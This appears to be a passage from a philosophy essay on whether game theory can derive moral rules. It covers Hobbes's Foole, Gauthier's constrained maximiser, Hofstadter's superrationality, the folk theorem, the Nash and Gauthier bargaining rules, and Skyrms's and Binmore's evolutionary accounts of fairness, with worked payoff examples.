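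Hobbes concentrates on cases where the other party has already done its part. Suppose two farmers, Ada and Ben, have crops that ripen a week apart, and Ada has helped Ben with his harvest in return for his promise to help with hers. With the soldiers' payoffs, Ben gets 2 if he keeps his promise and 3 if he stays at home, which leaves Ada with 0. He can't lose the help she has already given. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even people who reject the Foole's reasoning have to worry that their partners accept it. If Ada expects Ben to stay at home, she won't help him in the first place, and they will get 1 each.

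Hobbes replies that nobody can survive without allies. A man who breaks a covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, and no group that understands this will accept or keep him. He can live among others only through their mistakes, which he can't count on. If his treachery happens to benefit him, that luck doesn't make it wise. Hobbes adds that a man who seizes a throne teaches others to seize it from him.

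This is a good answer to anyone who openly breaks agreements. But a man who cheats in secret doesn't reveal that he is willing to cheat, and he can sometimes predict other people's mistakes. A swindler who has fooled fifty customers can reasonably expect to fool the next one. Hobbes also wanted a government strong enough to punish people who break covenants, but it can punish only the breaches it discovers.

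Another reply to the Foole is that he has miscounted his payoffs. Plato thought that injustice corrupts the soul, and that this is worse than any other misfortune. More modestly, Ben does better by keeping his promise if his guilt at breaking it would outweigh 1 unit of benefit. Many people would feel that much guilt, but the argument gives no reason to someone who feels none. Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, refuses to claim that greedy people really prefer, deep down, to be fair. If we put moral concern into people's preferences at the start, we can't claim to have derived morality from preferences. A better answer would work even if Ben cares only about his harvest.

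### The value of the next harvest

Hobbes's reply is strongest when people expect to meet again. Suppose Ada and Ben exchange help every year, and each will stop for good if the other ever fails to help. As with the farmers who met at every harvest, this threat can sustain cooperation if the future matters enough. Let *w* be the weight Ben gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Defecting gains him 1 this year and loses him 1 in every later year, and those losses are worth

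*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when this sum is at least 1, that is, when *w* is at least 1/2. Ben faces the same calculation every year, so he gains nothing by planning to defect later. The threat is also believable, since neither gains by helping someone who has stopped helping.

The weight *w* combines the chance of another round with the player's patience. If there is an 80 per cent chance of another harvest, and Ben values a benefit next year at 60 per cent of the same benefit today, then *w* is 0.48 and he will defect. Cooperation requires a bigger weight when the temptation is bigger. If Ben could get 11 by robbing Ada once, he would gain 9 now and lose 1 every year afterwards, so *w* would have to be at least 0.9. The Foole's heir faces a temptation of this kind, since he can gain a kingdom in one day.

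People don't follow this calculation very closely. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports an experiment in which people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots. Participants cooperated too much when the future had little weight and too little when it had a lot. Some never cooperated, and others always did. Those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking earned more. We can use the threshold to work out when cooperation would benefit a self-interested player, but it doesn't explain why many people actually cooperate.

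### Where retaliation fails

Suppose Ada is going to emigrate after the tenth harvest, and both farmers know it. In the tenth year neither has any future help to lose, so both defect. Since they will defect in the tenth year whatever happens in the ninth, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real people may not be sure that their partners will reason this far, so they may cooperate for a while. But defecting in the last round doesn't depend on a long chain of reasoning. The prospect of future help gives a man who is leaving town for good no reason to pay his debts.

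Cheating can be rational if it is likely to stay secret, even when the relationship has no end in sight. Suppose Ben could pretend to be ill when Ada needs him. If *w* is 0.9, he gains 1 by staying at home but loses 9 if she finds out and never helps him again. He does better by pretending whenever the chance that she finds out is below one in nine. David Hume described a "sensible knave" who keeps the general rule of honesty and takes advantage of all the exceptions. In a passage that Gauthier quotes, Hume admitted that it would be difficult to find an answer that would convince such a man.

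In larger communities people often change partners, but reputation can take the place of personal retaliation, as it does in the models where players help only those in good standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the economist Robert Sugden's similar strategy for keeping and breaking promises. If everyone else follows it and the future matters enough, each person does best by following it too. But people have to know who has cheated, and that becomes harder as the community grows. Cheats can also move to places where nobody knows them.

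In some large groups, members can't retaliate in kind against one cheater without harming everyone else. Gauthier's example is a group of factories that pollute the air they all use. Suppose there are 100 of them, a filter costs 10, and each unfiltered chimney costs every factory 1, including its owner. If they all fit filters, each pays 10. If none does, each loses 100. But a filter saves its owner only 1, so every factory does better without one whatever the others do. If one factory removes its filter, another can retaliate by removing its own, but the smoke will also harm the 98 that kept theirs. The group could fine polluters instead, but then somebody has to inspect the chimneys and collect the fines.

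Some partners can't retaliate. A woman promises her dying friend that she will look after his dog, and nobody else hears the promise. Once he is dead, she can break it without losing anyone's future cooperation. Most people think she ought to keep her word anyway, so moral duty seems to extend further than the threat of retaliation. Where the threat does work, it can support many arrangements, including unfair ones.

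### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that keeping an agreement can be rational even when the parties meet only once. He asks which disposition, or settled way of making choices, a rational person would choose. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever will benefit her most at that moment. A constrained maximiser does her part in a fair arrangement, as determined by Gauthier's bargaining rule, if she expects the others to do theirs and she gains from everyone doing so. If she expects the others to defect, she defects too.

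If people can see each other's dispositions perfectly, two constrained maximisers in a prisoner's dilemma will both cooperate, and every other pair will defect.

| | Ben is constrained | Ben is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada is constrained** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ada is straightforward** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Ada does at least as well by being constrained whether or not Ben is, and she does better if he is. If she can see that Ben thinks like the Foole, she won't help him, so he can't get the 3 that the Foole hoped to get by accepting help and giving none. This answer doesn't depend on future rounds, so it applies even to the last harvest before Ada emigrates.

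Ben might only pretend to be constrained. Gauthier replies that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. As Koons (1994) summarises the argument, others are more likely to take someone for a constrained maximiser if that person really is one. Whether real constraint is worth having then depends on how often people misjudge each other's dispositions.

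Dividing the payoffs by 3 gives 1 for exploiting someone, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser deceives a constrained one, who cooperates and gets nothing. In all other encounters both players defect and get 1/3.

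A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r*. If they recognise each other, she gets 1/3 more than she would from mutual defection. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − *r*, and if he deceives her she gets 1/3 less. Her expected payoff is

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains only by deceiving constrained ones, and each success gives him 2/3 more than mutual defection. His expected payoff is

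1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

Constraint pays when the first amount is larger. Subtracting 1/3 from both and multiplying by 3 gives *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, which simplifies to *rp* > *q*(1 + *r*). Dividing by *rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser does better than a straightforward one only if successful recognition (*p*) is more than three times as likely as exploitation (*q*). When *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1, the constrained maximiser expects a utility of about 0.42 and the straightforward one about 0.37. If *q* rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximiser does better, with about 0.43 compared with 0.38. The required ratio falls to about 2.1 when nine people in ten are constrained and rises to 11 when only one in ten is.

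So constraint can be the better choice even when people often misjudge each other. Sugden points out in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Gauthier shows only that constraint is better if people can read each other well enough and enough of them are constrained. Gauthier then adds informal guesses about how far real people meet these conditions. He accepts that constraint would not be the better choice in "a world of Fooles". With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.1, it is better only if more than a fifth of the population is already constrained. A population below that level could stay there indefinitely, although everyone would be better off if everyone became constrained.

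The same difficulty arises if we ask how the population came to be constrained. Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to one rational person entering a population of people who simply follow rules. The calculation treats *r* as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition at the same time, *r* depends on what they choose. Each person would then need a reason to expect enough others to choose constraint. Franssen also allows for cases where one constrained maximiser accidentally exploits another, which the formula above leaves out.

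The formula also gives everyone the same *q*, although some people are much better liars than others. With the other numbers unchanged, so that half the population is constrained, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.1 for ordinary people, a liar who can deceive more than a quarter of the constrained maximisers he meets does better by staying unconstrained. Gauthier has no argument to give this man, who is just the sort of person the Foole would like to be. On Gauthier's account, he would also have less reason to deal honestly with gullible people than with perceptive ones, whereas most people think it is worse to cheat the gullible.

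A similar problem arises with people who help everyone unconditionally. A constrained maximiser cooperates with them and, in the original payoffs, gets 2. Someone who cooperated with constrained maximisers but cheated unconditional helpers would get 2 from the first group and 3 from the second. The constrained maximisers could refuse to deal with her, but each would then get 1 instead of 2, so they would need a reason to make that sacrifice. If advantage is the only test, it seems rational to adopt a disposition that is less just than Gauthier's.

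### Hofstadter's superrationality

A third answer to the Foole doesn't need people to read each other's characters. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose "cooperate" or "defect" without consulting anyone. Each person's choice counted as their move against all nineteen others. For each pair, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would earn $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints the letter and describes the replies.

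Hofstadter thought that all the players should cooperate. If reason determines the right choice in his game, all perfectly rational players will make the same choice, just as a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Either they all cooperate and get $57 each, or they all defect and get $19 each, and every player prefers $57. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and expect one another to do so.

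Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Robert Axelrod, whose work had shown the value of cooperation in repeated games, defected without hesitation because this game had only one round. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision but could not justify cooperating, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. Some cooperators had reasons that Hofstadter considered wrong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be swindled into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than be the swindler, and Charles Brenner didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector.

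The result shows the risk of acting on Hofstadter's claim among real people, though it doesn't refute the claim itself, which is about perfectly rational players. Suppose you think that each of the others will make the same choice as you with probability *m*, whichever choice you make. You then expect 3*m* dollars from each of them if you cooperate and *m* + 5(1 − *m*) if you defect, so cooperating is better only if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In the actual game, each cooperator made the same choice as only 5 of the other 19 players.

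Many game theorists would reject the argument even if *m* were 1. They agree that perfect reasoners will all choose alike, but think they will all defect, because defecting earns more whatever the others do. If they are right, a player who cooperates has made a mistake, and nothing guarantees that the others will make it too. Hofstadter answers that a player who finds a convincing argument for either choice must expect the others to find it too, so she can't consistently hope to be the only defector. This is a good reason not to expect the $95 a lone defector would earn, but it doesn't show that her decision affects whether the others cooperate. The decision theorist Abram Demski observes that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. Demski infers from Hofstadter's examples the principle that a player in a symmetric game should reason as if she controlled the other player's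 policy. The objection to this principle is that she doesn't control the other player's policy.

Even people who accept the principle may find it hard to rely on. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, imagined twenty people sitting alone, each with a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If each of the other nineteen is 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that they all do is 14 per cent, and holding back is worth about $135 on average. At 88 per cent it is worth only about $88, less than the $100 for pressing. Each player can work this out and see that the others may be worrying about it too. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and notes that clever people may succumb to it fastest.

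Superrationality also fails to answer the Foole in the case Hobbes thought most important. Hofstadter says you should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes, because whatever reasoning convinces you has presumably convinced them. But Ben has already watched Ada harvest his crop, so he would know she had cooperated even if he defected. The argument also works only between people in similar positions. A landlord and a tenant who can't leave don't face the same choice, so the landlord has no reason to expect his decision to match the tenant's.

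### Should we judge acts or dispositions?

Gauthier's answer covers Ben's case, since a constrained maximiser would keep the promise even after Ada had helped. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument in two stages. First, it is rational to acquire a constrained maximiser's disposition because people who have it do best. Second, once someone has it, it is rational to act on it. Most philosophers who reject Gauthier's answer object that the second stage doesn't follow from the first.

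In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug and become someone who would burn his savings, but burning them would still be irrational.

Another of Parfit's cases is more favourable to Gauthier. A man's car breaks down in the desert, and the only passing driver will rescue him in return for a reward when they reach the man's home. The man can't lie convincingly, so if he is the kind of person who wouldn't pay once he was safe, the driver will see this and leave him there. The driver stops because he correctly foresees that the man will pay, so paying is part of the plan that saves the man's life, whereas in the robbery the drug would have worked just as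 well if the man had left his savings alone.

This difference lets Gauthier reject the drug case without giving up his own view. "Rationality is transmitted from making an agreement, to keeping the agreement," he wrote in 1979, accepting that this required changing the usual idea that a rational person always maximises. A critic can still say that once the man is home, paying gains him nothing. Gauthier and the critic both describe the case accurately, but they disagree about whether to call an act rational because it belongs to the best plan or because it is the best act available at the time.

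Sugden gives a reason to think the usual standard is incomplete anyway. Two footballers on the same team must each go left or right without talking. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 per cent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. Clearly they should go right. Yet each has reason to go right only if he expects the other to, and the other is in the same position, so the usual theory gives neither player a decisive reason to do so. They can solve the problem by asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what he will do?" Sugden interprets Gauthier's constrained maximisers as asking the first question too.

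This makes constrained maximisation look less eccentric, but the footballers share a goal and Ada and Ben don't. A footballer gives up nothing by asking what the team should do, while Ben gives up 1 if he asks what he and Ada should do. The desert case shows why, before the harvest, he might have wanted to be someone who would ask that question. But if he has never been that sort of person and already has Ada's help, it doesn't give him a reason to start now.

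### Agreements nobody made

Ben has made a promise, but moral rules also apply to people who have promised nothing, such as a factory owner who has never met her neighbours. Gauthier says that the agreement is usually hypothetical, one that rational people would have made if they had bargained. But if keeping an agreement is rational because making it was, this reasoning doesn't apply to an agreement that nobody made. Similarly, if the man with the safe had no drug, the fact that it would have been rational to take it gives him no reason to behave as if he had.

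It is also unclear which hypothetical agreement should count. Suppose a flood has ruined Ada's land and spared Ben's. Before either knew where the river would flood, both would have agreed to share the losses. If they bargained today, Ben would agree to much less. Gauthier has to explain why Ben should now follow one of these agreements rather than the other, and it is hard to see how he could do so by appealing only to what Ben wants.

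Gauthier later replied that a whole society can't actually bargain over its principles, but that living by the principles its members would have chosen brings it as close as possible to a voluntary association. That ideal appeals to people who value consent. Ben may not value consent, though, and Gauthier set out to give reasons even to people who don't.

A more modest defence is that imagined agreements save trouble. Sugden discusses an example by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a husband and wife lose each other in a department store. Each can go to the place they would have agreed on if they had discussed the problem beforehand. Similarly, two people who recognise each other as cooperative can skip the threats and haggling and adopt terms that both would have accepted. This gives ordinary self-interested people some reason to care about hypothetical agreements. But the couple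 both want to meet, so neither is tempted to go elsewhere. The reason to follow an imagined agreement is much weaker when one person would gain by ignoring it.

### The wrong kind of reason

A driver knocks a cyclist off her bicycle for amusement, breaking her leg, and gets away with it. On Gauthier's account, if the driver acted irrationally, it is because a disposition to do such things makes him a less attractive partner, so he loses the benefits of cooperation. The cyclist's injury matters only indirectly. She cares about her leg, so she would have insisted on a rule against such attacks before agreeing to anything else. This makes his mistake a failure to look after his own interests, like selling a house too cheaply. But if he later feels guilty, he will presumably think about what he did to her, and people who blame him will blame him for hurting her rather than for managing his affairs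 badly.

This is a serious objection to the idea that cruelty is wrong because it is imprudent. It is less damaging if Gauthier is only trying to give the driver a reason to stop. People who already care about the cyclist have a better reason not to hurt her, and Gauthier's theory allows them to act on it. His argument is for people who don't care. If reasons depend on what a person wants, any reason for an indifferent driver to stop must depend on something else he wants. Without Gauthier's argument, a theory of this kind would give him even less reason to stop.

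Gauthier also thinks that cooperation can change what people want. Musicians may join an orchestra for the money, come to value the music they make together, and then come to care about each other. Mutual advantage would explain why the arrangement is stable, while most of the members' motives would come from affection. This is plausible for many people, but it depends on their psychology. A person who never develops such feelings will still regard every moral rule as a burden and look for safe opportunities to avoid it. But most people feel this way about at least some duties, such as paying taxes, and still think they ought to perform them.

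Gauthier only ever claimed that his argument justified part of what people call morality. In 1979 he concluded that it gave a rational justification for distributive justice, the fair sharing of what people gain by cooperating. He thought no similar argument would justify any important part of the rest, because self-interested people have reason to accept only those constraints that benefit all of them. He was still unwilling to abandon some of the principles this left without a justification.

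## Does game theory pick out one set of moral rules?

Gauthier's constrained maximisers keep only agreements that are fair by his bargaining rule, so his theory needs a way to identify a fair agreement. Step 3 likewise needs game theory to pick out a single set of rules. But a repeated game usually has a vast number of stable solutions, many of them unfair.

### The folk theorem

Suppose Ada and Ben face the soldiers' payoffs at every harvest and follow a three-year cycle. They help each other in the first two years. In the third, Ben helps Ada but she stays at home. If either breaks the pattern, the other will never help again. Ada's payoff averages (2 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 2.33 a year, and Ben's averages (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.33.

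Ben is exploited, but he would get only 1 a year if cooperation ended. His temptation to cheat is strongest in the year before he has to work for nothing. If he gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.9, defecting then is worth 3 + 9 = 12 to him, and continuing the cycle is worth about 13.4. So he continues, and Ada has even less reason to stop. The cycle is a Nash equilibrium, as equal cooperation is.

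If the players are more patient, they can sustain a bargain that is worse for Ben. If he helps Ada without getting help in return in 49 years out of every 100, he averages 1.02 and she averages 2.49. A stable bargain can't push his average below 1, because he can always get that much by refusing to help. Wasteful arrangements can also be stable. If the farmers help each other only every other year, they average 1.5 each, and the same threat can keep them to that arrangement.

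The general result is the folk theorem, which several game theorists discovered independently in the early 1950s. As Binmore (2006) states it in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, if two players care enough about the future, any outcome that both prefer to the state of nature (what they get without an agreement) can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Binmore complains that the fuss over tit-for-tat has hidden this. Showing that cooperation can be stable is easy, but saying which of the many cooperative equilibria people should expect or choose is much harder. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* likewise calls choosing among these equilibria the fundamental problem that individuals in a society face.

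Punishment by third parties further widens the range of norms that can be stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that almost any norm could become stable if enough members of a group are willing to police it, whether or not the norm helps anyone. A village could sustain a ban on lending tools to outsiders in the same way as a ban on theft.

An obvious way to narrow the options is to require efficiency, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. This excludes helping only every other year, but not the three-year cycle, because any change that helps Ben would leave Ada worse off. Equal cooperation does stand out in this game because the two farmers are in identical positions, but most people who have to agree on something are in different positions.

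### Where should Adam and Eve meet?

A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one agreement from all those the parties could reach. Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* reproduces an example from one of Binmore's books. Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten locations, which they value differently. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2, which is the disagreement point.

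| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adam** | 0 | 6 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 28 | 34 | 40 | 44 | 46 |
| **Eve** | 36 | 36 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 22 | 18 | 8 | 0 |

Adam and Eve both prefer any location from 2 to 9 to not meeting, and all eight locations are efficient. An egalitarian would choose location 6, where both gain equally over the disagreement point: Adam gains 28 − 4 = 24 and Eve gains 26 − 2 = 24. A utilitarian would choose location 8, which has the largest total payoff, 40 + 18 = 58.

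In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the two gains and choosing the location with the largest product. At location 7 the product is 30 × 20 = 600, while at 6 and 8 it is 576. Binmore treats Nash's rule as a prediction of what rational people would agree to if they bargained face to face and used whatever power they had. The other two rules express ideas of fairness.

Gauthier's original rule measures each person's concession as a share of the most that person could have hoped to gain, and selects the location where the larger concession is smallest. The most Adam can hope for is a gain of 40, at location 9, since Eve would rather not meet at all than go to 10. The most Eve can hope for is a gain of 34, at location 2. At location 6 Adam concedes 40 per cent and Eve 29 per cent. At location 7 Adam concedes 25 per cent and Eve 41 per cent. The rule narrowly selects location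 6, because its larger concession is 40 per cent rather than 41.

Now suppose Adam has another invitation and would get 16 instead of 4 if he and Eve failed to meet. The locations are as good as before, but three of the four rules move the meeting in Adam's favour.

| Rule | Choice if Adam's fallback is 4 | Choice if it is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal gains** | 6 | 7 (the closest to equal) |
| **Gauthier's rule** | 6 | 7 |
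| **Nash's rule** | 7 | 8 |
| **Largest total** | 8 | 8 |

Anyone who uses one of the first three rules to work out what is fair therefore needs to know which disagreement point to start from. There is nothing wrong with getting bargaining power from an invitation, but the rules treat it the same way as the power of a landowner whose fallback is better than his labourers' because his grandfather stole the land.

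### What each rule gives up

Nash defended his rule by listing axioms, or conditions that any reasonable solution should meet, and proving that his rule meets them. Bruner (2018), in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, compares the four rules by the axioms they meet (for two people, Gauthier's rule is equivalent to one named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky). Each rule fails at least one axiom that sounds reasonable.

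One axiom is that removing options nobody was going to choose should not change the choice. Suppose locations 1 and 2 close. Neither was a serious candidate, but Eve's best hope is now location 3, so she gives up only 37.5 per cent of it at location 7. This is less than the 40 per cent that Adam gives up at location 6, so Gauthier's rule moves the meeting to location 7. The closure does not change the choice under the other three rules.

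Gauthier's rule does better on monotonicity, the idea that people shouldn't lose when the available options improve. Suppose location 9 gives Eve 17.5 instead of 8, and nothing else changes. Nash's rule now selects location 9, where the product of the gains is largest, at 40 × 15.5 = 620. The utilitarian rule also selects it, because its total of 61.5 is the largest. Eve used to get 22 under Nash's rule and 18 under the utilitarian rule, so both now leave her worse off even though the change only improved her options. Gauthier's rule and equal gains still select location 6.

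Equal gains passes both tests, but it requires comparing Adam's utility with Eve's. Each person's numbers represent how much that person prefers one location to another, so halving all of Adam's numbers would represent the same preferences. Yet halving them changes the location selected by equal gains from 6 to 8, and the location with the largest total from 8 to 3. Nash's and Gauthier's rules still select the same locations.

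| Rule | Ignores unused options | Respects monotonicity | Works without comparing utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal gains** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Gauthier's rule** | No | Yes, if each person's best hope is unchanged | Yes |
| **Nash's rule** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Largest total** | Yes | No | No |

Mathematicians can prove which axioms are compatible, but not which one to give up when they conflict. Someone who chooses equal gains because it protects Eve, or the largest total because it does the most good, is relying on a view about what matters, which may be a good view but doesn't follow from the structure of the game.

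### Dividing a cake

Perhaps evolution picks out one set of moral rules even though reason alone does not. Brian Skyrms tested this idea with a simpler problem, in which two players each demand a share of a cake without consulting each other. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999) points out that rational players could make any combination of demands, because the best demand depends on what each expects the other to ask for.

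*Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) describes Skyrms's basic model, in which players inherit one of three demands for a share of a cake. Modest players demand 1/3 and always get it. Fair players demand 1/2 and get it unless they meet someone greedy. Greedy players demand 2/3 and get it only when they meet someone modest. Players meet at random, and those who get more cake have more offspring.

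Equal division is the only evolutionarily stable strategy of the three. In a population of fair players, each gets 1/2, while a modest newcomer gets 1/3 and a greedy one gets nothing. But a population can also settle into a mix in which half the players are modest and half greedy. The modest always get 1/3, and the greedy get 2/3 half the time, which also averages 1/3. A fair newcomer gets 1/2 half the time, an average of only 1/4, and so dies out. Selection maintains this mix even though it wastes a third of the cake on average.

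Which outcome evolves depends on the starting mix. Fair players do well unless there are many greedy ones, and the greedy can't last without modest players to exploit. Under the replicator dynamics, fair players take over whenever they start as at least a fifth of the population. If every starting mix is equally likely, roughly 70 per cent lead to equal division and the rest to the greedy and modest mix. This gives step 3 some support, but less than its defenders hoped for, because evolution doesn't always lead to the correct morality.

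Skyrms found that the wasteful mix virtually disappears if players tend to meet their own kind. Suppose players whose type makes up a share *p* of the population meet their own type with probability *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) instead of *p*. Greedy players now meet each other more often, and get nothing when they do, so the mix shifts until 62.5 per cent of players are modest. A few fair newcomers can then invade. They meet each other a fifth of the time and modest players half the time, so they average 0.35, slightly more than the 1/3 everyone else gets.

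D'Arms and colleagues ask why players should meet their own kind. Relatives often live near each other, which could explain it for genes, but Skyrms wanted his explanation to cover learning and culture too. If players can influence whom they meet, the fair have a reason to seek each other out, the greedy have a reason to avoid each other, and the modest have no reason to care whom they meet. When D'Arms and colleagues let only the fair players seek their own kind, the wasteful mix became stable again. When they also let the greedy avoid each other to the same degree, the range of starting points leading to that mix grew by about 67 per cent. It grew by another 13 per cent when being choosy reduced a player's payoff.

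Neighbourhoods may provide the clustering that Skyrms needs. Alexander and Skyrms placed players on a grid, where they bargained with their neighbours and imitated successful ones. Equal division almost always won, and quickly. *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation* (2022) found that if players first decide whether to cooperate and then bargain over what they have produced, both cooperation and fair division become more likely than when each problem is modelled separately. These results make equal division less of a coincidence, but they depend on how people learn. D'Arms and colleagues observe that a clever player surrounded by modest people would demand 2/3 instead of imitating them.

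Skyrms called his result perhaps "a beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice, and later stressed that he had meant this as a modest claim. In his model, players in identical positions divide a windfall. If Ada baked the cake and Ben only cut it, few people would think that fairness requires equal slices. According to *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, most evolutionary models equate fairness with equality and so leave open whether they can explain proportional division. In the paper's own model, people choose their partners, and each person's alternatives determine their share of the gains.

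### The result depends on the set-up

Bruner tested the four bargaining rules against each other by treating each as a strategy. Players apply their own rule to a variety of bargaining problems, and if their rules recommend different agreements, they get only the disagreement point. Under these assumptions, no rule can displace another that is already common. A lone utilitarian among egalitarians, for example, repeatedly fails to reach agreement. Any of the four rules can therefore persist as a convention, like driving on the left or the right.

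To get a more definite answer, Bruner lets players whose rules conflict change the set of options under discussion and apply their rules again. They often reach agreement this way, and the utilitarian rule is then stable in a way the others are not. He also shows that, under some conditions, a community of Gauthier's constrained maximisers can be undermined by people who are equally selective about their partners but prefer a different bargaining rule. Disagreement about what is fair can thus be as disruptive as the straightforward maximisers Gauthier worried about. The utilitarian rule is again the most stable.

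A different set-up favours a different rule. Bruner's *Nash, bargaining and evolution* looks at problems in which the players are in different positions and finds a strong tendency towards Nash's rule. Volkov discusses one of these problems, in which two musicians, Matthew and Luke, each want to practise while the other is silent. With one set of payoffs, Matthew gets 4 and Luke gets 3 if only Matthew plays, while Matthew gets 3 and Luke gets 4 if only Luke plays. If both play, Matthew gets 0 and Luke gets 1. With both playing as the disagreement point, the product of their gains is 4 × 2 = 8 when only Matthew plays and 3 × 3 = 9 when only Luke does. Populations tend to evolve towards Matthew giving up his playing time entirely. He loses because the noise is worse for him than for Luke, which is a poor reason to think that he ought to be silent.

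Bruner describes his 2018 analysis as a proof of possibility, which seems right. Together the two studies suggest that selection favours the utilitarian rule under some conditions and Nash's under others. Using either result in step 3 would require showing that the model matches the conditions in which people actually settle disputes, and then giving a reason to prefer the rule that selection favours.

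### Binmore's theory of fairness

The economist Ken Binmore accepts that there are too many equilibria, and thinks people evolved a sense of fairness so they could settle on one quickly, without a fight or a long negotiation. For example, when guests at a dinner party share a dish that is in short supply, they rarely discuss how to divide it. Each takes a portion that the others accept. This doesn't require anyone to be noble, because nobody gains by breaking an equilibrium alone.

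On his account, people settle on the deal they would have made if none of them had known whose place they would occupy. He takes this device from the philosopher John Rawls, but treats it as a description of an evolved habit. He suggests that the habit began when relatives insured each other against hunger. A hunter who doesn't know whether he will be lucky tomorrow has a reason to agree that the lucky will feed the unlucky. People later extended the habit to strangers by treating them as if they were family.

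Binmore argues that where no outside authority enforces agreements, this kind of fairness leads to equal gains, weighted by each person's worth. If Adam's worth is 3 and Eve's is 2, a fair agreement gives Adam 3 units of gain for every 2 of hers. He connects this with psychological experiments in which people share gains in proportion to what they think each person deserves. The principle is supposed to be universal, while the weights come from culture. In an eighteenth-century household, for example, a poor relation would have had a low weight and been expected to take a small helping at dinner.

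This explains how moralities can have something in common and still differ, but it gives little support to step 3. In the Meeting Game, location 6 is fair if Adam and Eve have equal weights, location 7 if their weights are 3 and 2, and location 9 if they are 40 and 6. With suitable weights, almost any efficient arrangement can count as fair under the universal principle, including one that most people would call oppression.

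Binmore expects social evolution to adjust the weights until the fair agreement matches the one Nash's rule selects. In the Meeting Game this produces the weights of 3 and 2, since Adam gains 30 and Eve 20 at location 7. Fairness would then give each side roughly what it could have got by hard bargaining. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, quotes Binmore's acknowledgement that the weights reflect "the historical accidents frozen into the power structure" of the existing social contract. Ślepowroński concludes that the theory fails to justify the egalitarian policies Binmore favours and could even be used against them.

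Gintis doubts Binmore's account of how agreements survive. Binmore assumes that people care about themselves and their relatives, and keep agreements with others because cheats get caught and punished. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, reports Gintis's argument that cooperation between such people collapses if detection is even slightly unreliable. This seems a serious problem for a theory about hunter-gatherers, because someone who found honey alone in the forest could easily eat some and hide the rest.

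Seabright turns the point into a dilemma. If early humans watched each other closely enough to deter selfish cheats, they were together often enough to bargain openly, so a sense of fairness would have given them no advantage. It might even have been a handicap against rivals who pressed for more. If they did not watch each other that closely, fairness could have been useful, but selfish people would have broken the agreements it recommended. Seabright considers the reply that one witness may deter a cheat, while bargaining needs everyone present. He finds it unlikely because the witness must also fear punishment for failing to act, which requires someone to watch the witness.

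His own solution is that people are not so selfish. Many return kindness and resent cheating even when doing so leaves them worse off. Only a few people need to be like this, because others will then behave well to earn their trust. Seabright thinks Binmore could accept this and keep most of his theory, which is plausible. But it complicates step 3. If people's attitudes to kindness and cheating help determine which arrangements are stable, then a game theorist needs to know those attitudes before she can list the equilibria, so she can't derive the attitudes from the list.

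### Would everyone converge on the same rules?

Someone who accepts all this may still hope that the many equilibria are temporary, and that societies, or even different intelligent species, will eventually discover the same best set of rules, as they would discover the same arithmetic. Hutchins expects something like this for a core of rules. Binmore also expects the standards that people in a society use to compare each other's welfare to converge in the long run.

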